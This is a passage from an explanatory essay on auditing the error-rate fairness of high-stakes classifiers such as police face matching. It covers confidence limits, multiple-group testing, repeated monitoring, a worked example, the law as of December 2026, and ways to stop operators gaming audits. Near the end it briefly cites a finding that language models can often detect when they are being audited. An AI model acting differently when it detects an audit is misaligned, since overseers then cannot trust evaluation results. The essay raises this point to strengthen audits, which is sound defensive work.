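Tang and colleagues designed their main test to avoid wrongly accusing a system of a violation, which suits a regulator who is about to impose a fine. For a system that can get someone killed, the operator should carry the burden of proof and be allowed to use the system only if the upper confidence limit on each group's error rate is below the permitted maximum. An operator with a small sample will then fail because its upper limits will be high, whereas under the usual rule a small sample helps the operator by making a violation hard to prove.

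A verdict near the pass mark can change even when the data stay the same. *Same Model, Different People* reran the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose range contained the pass mark changed, while none of the 43 whose range excluded it did. Auditors should record the exact settings and treat a narrow pass as undecided.

#### Many groups at once

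With 24 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, auditors should expect about one false alarm if every group's gap is exactly at the tolerance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms to 5%. Auditors rank the groups by p-value, from the strongest evidence of a violation to the weakest, and compare the smallest p-value with 5%/24, the next with 2 × 5%/24 and so on. They flag every group down to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Tang and colleagues prove that this works with their test for groups that don't overlap, so the proof covers a list with "Black women" and "Black men" but not one with "Black people" and "women".

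Looser screening tests can give early warning. In simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the strict test caught 12% of the violations and the screening test caught 46%. A sensible plan would use the strict test on a few main groups, screen the smaller combinations, and use a fresh sample to confirm any warning from the screening.

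### Repeated checks without false alarms

A classifier's error rates change when the threshold, the software or the people it judges change, so one audit isn't enough. But an auditor who tests every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are probably right at any single check from monitors that are probably right at every check for as long as they run. Only the second kind lets an auditor look at the results at any time and act on them.

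A simple way to get that guarantee is to divide the 5% among the checks. Check number *k* gets 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), which is 2.5% for the first check, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checks there are. Later checks have to meet a stricter standard, but if auditors pool all the data so far, the growing sample offsets much of this. Auditors can also check cases one by one and stop once the evidence is strong, if they fix the stopping rule in advance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops such a test for outsiders who can see only a system's outputs, and finds that results remain ambiguous when the true gap is near the tolerance.

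A pooled average reacts slowly to a sudden change in the error rate. The usual tool for detecting one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total that adds each month's errors minus an allowance and never goes below zero. Suppose auditors check 100 flags a month, expect two errors, and set the allowance at 3.3 and the alarm at 6. If they find 2, 4, 5, 6 and 5 errors in successive months, the sum runs 0, 0.7, 2.4, 5.1 and 6.8, and the alarm goes off in the fifth month, although no single month looked extreme. *KAISEN* (2026) applies this method to gaps between patient groups in medical risk models, and reports both the average time until a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. Operators need both figures because a higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The paper describes this part of its work as an initial probe.

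Each software update needs its own audit. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) simulated 2,000 audits of whether an update had changed the gap between groups. One method of calculating the range of plausible changes reached a conclusion in 81 audits, and three of those conclusions were wrong (4%). A less cautious method reached 419 conclusions, of which 43 were wrong (10%). With smaller audits, the less cautious method reached 572 conclusions, of which 64 were wrong (11%). An operator who wants quick answers after each update will get more of them from the less reliable method.

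### Safeguards that the death penalty record supports

Auditors should draw their sample before an irreversible action is taken, because an error may never be recorded afterwards, as the case of Marcellus Williams shows. For a targeting system, this means checking a random sample of the target list before any strike, and again after each change to the score that makes someone a target.

Waiting allows time for evidence of a mistake to emerge, which took decades in many death-row exonerations. An operator can set the delay by recording in its audit how long each wrong flag took to discover. If alibi checks expose nearly all wrong face matches within four days, police lose little by waiting four days before making an arrest, unless the suspect is dangerous or likely to flee.

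The operator also has to keep the evidence. Virginia could not have retested its old convictions without it. For a classifier, the file should hold the input, the score, the threshold, the software version, the other candidate matches and the name of whoever approved the action. Keeping everyone's data in the live system creates new chances of a false match, unlike keeping a sealed case file. According to Bot Mutiny, UK police inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which creates this risk.

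Auditors should keep reviewing a case after the operator reduces the penalty. Otherwise errors may go unnoticed, as they do when prisoners are moved off death row. People should stay in the pool that auditors sample from even if police have released them but kept them on a watchlist, or if their closed account has been reopened with restrictions.

The audit should not rely on complaints to find errors, because complaints would have missed most of the people whom Houston's drug retests cleared. Officials there also left proof of innocence in their files for years, so the audit plan needs a deadline for telling wrongly flagged people and correcting their records.

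### A worked example

A hypothetical national police agency wants to use face-match software to support arrest warrants. Officers would submit a crime-scene image and a photograph of someone whom a tip or a witness had brought to their attention, and the software would report whether the faces match. For the first year, the agency runs the software on 120,000 such people, but nobody sees the results, so they can't lead to arrests or influence the investigations.

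The agency publishes its rules before the year starts. It will use the software only if the upper confidence limit of the false discovery rate is below 4% in every group. A group's gap with white men counts as a violation if the gap's lower confidence limit is above 1 percentage point. If any group fails, the remedy will apply to everyone, since a separate rule for one race would probably be unlawful. For brevity, this example has only four groups, so there are four tests of the 4% limit and three of the gaps. Dividing the 5% chance of error among seven tests raises the sample needed to tell 4% from 2% from 1,140 to about 1,570, so the auditors check 1,600 flagged people in each group. They also check 400 unflagged people in each group, mixed in with the others so that reviewers can't tell who was flagged.

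| Group | People compared | Flagged | Wrong flags in 1,600 checks | False discovery rate | Upper limit | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Black men | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| White women | 20,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| White men | 40,000 | 10,000 | 24 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The upper limits are 2.45 standard errors above the measured rates. The last column gives the false positive rate. Of the 4,000 Black women the software flagged, it flagged about 5%, or 200, wrongly. The auditors also checked 400 unflagged Black women and found that 388 (97%) were not the person in the image, which suggests that the same is true of 15,520 of all 16,000 unflagged Black women. The false positive rate for Black women is therefore 200 out of 15,720, or 1.3%. Checking 400 is enough because the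 rate would barely change if the true figure were 95% or 99% instead of 97%.

The software fails because the upper limit for Black women is above 4%. Their gap with white men is 3.5 points, with a lower limit of 2.0, so the auditors also certify a violation. The 1-point gaps for Black men and white women could be between about −0.2 and 2.2 points, so the auditors leave them undecided. Across the four groups, the software would have wrongly matched about 700 people in the year, including more Black men (250) than Black women, because police compared twice as many Black men as Black women.

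The agency raises the threshold for everyone. It can use the cases it has already checked to choose the new threshold, but not to prove that it works, because a threshold chosen to fit those cases may do worse on new ones. So the agency runs the software silently for another year, and it flags about a quarter fewer people. In a fresh set of 1,600 checks per group, 32 flags are wrong for Black women (2%), 16 each for Black men and white women (1%), and 8 for white men (0.5%). The highest upper limit is now 2.9%, and every group passes.

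The ratio between Black women and white men has risen from 3.3 to 4, while the gap has fallen from 3.5 points to 1.5. The new gap has a lower limit of about 0.5, so it isn't a certified violation, but the auditors can't call it acceptable either. Under its published rules, the agency may start using the software, with monthly checks and a file for every match. The agency has lost a year, and it loses about 860 correct matches of Black women annually, in exchange for far fewer wrongful arrests.

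All of this assumes the auditors can settle every case. If they can't, a cautious agency would count unsettled flags as wrong when applying its 4% limit, which would also give it a reason to keep good evidence.

### What the law required in December 2026

Few laws in force require anything like this audit. The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in policing, employment and credit as high-risk and requires their makers to document, among other things, how accurate they are for the specific groups on whom customers will use them. But the EU postponed those duties in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to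 *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Other high-risk deadlines move to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act sets no maximum gap in accuracy between groups, and it doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

Virginia had one of the most specific rules in the United States, which expired on 1 July 2026, as the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) confirms. The campus police version, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, allowed only software with at least 98% true positives in a federal test and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The 98% measures how often software finds the right person. The UK police software would have met that figure at the setting where it gave false matches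 in 9.9% of searches for Black women, and the law did not say how small "minimal" was. Its other safeguards were better. Police could not cite a match in a warrant application and had to keep records good enough for use after a conviction. The replacement text forbids campus police to deploy the technology unless a statute expressly allows it, and contains no test of error rates.

Washington State still requires public agencies to make face recognition vendors enable independent tests, including tests for unfair performance differences by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability (Revised Code of Washington, *Performance differences across subpopulations*). If a test finds such differences, the vendor has 90 days to mitigate them, according to the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020). The law does not set a numerical threshold for "unfair."

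Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI act, which would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, before it took effect. The new law drops that duty and starts on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the annual impact assessments, but companies must still keep records and disclose their use of the AI systems it covers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

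British public bodies already have a duty to consider how their practices affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check live face recognition for bias. The government has since said that independent testing satisfies the duty, according to Computer Weekly. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law requiring independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asked, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), who would decide whether a technology was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough staff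 and expertise to audit forces.

The Home Office also says tests have proven that a new face-search algorithm, due to reach police forces in 2027, is "without bias". techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* similarly reports that testers found no statistically significant differences at current police settings. As with the earlier UK test, neither claim means much without the sample sizes. A new law would be more useful if it required testers to publish the number of people in each group, the upper limit of each error rate and the tolerance they set beforehand.

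### Cost, missing data and gaming

The first audit in the example needs 8,000 checks. At two hours each, they would take 16,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year, which many police forces could not afford. But checking 1,600 flags gives almost the same precision whether the software flagged 10,000 people or 10 million, so small forces that use the same software at the same threshold can share one audit and then run smaller checks on their own images. If even a shared audit is too expensive, the operator can still use the software for reversible decisions.

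Many organisations don't record race, and some aren't allowed to. Tang and colleagues list missing race data as an unsolved problem for their method. Guessing race from names or addresses makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 4% and 2%, and the guess puts a fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates become 3.6% and 2.4%, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.2. It is better to ask people in the audit sample directly and keep their answers away from the staff who run the system. In the example, that means asking 8,000 people instead of recording the race of 120,000. The EU amendments help because they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick reports. Some people will refuse to answer, and the auditors should report how many refused in each category of result.

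Operators may also try to game the audit. A vendor can tune its software to a known test, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that language models can often detect an audit. Drawing the sample from real decisions that the operator has already logged prevents both problems, because nobody knows at the time of a decision whether auditors will check it. An operator could also close the gap between groups by making more mistakes about the group with the lower error rate, which the limit on each group's error rate is meant to prevent. Operators can also relabel a flag as a "lead" to keep it out of the count. Auditors can counter this by working back from arrests to find every one that began with the software, as Detroit agreed to do for its face recognition warrants.
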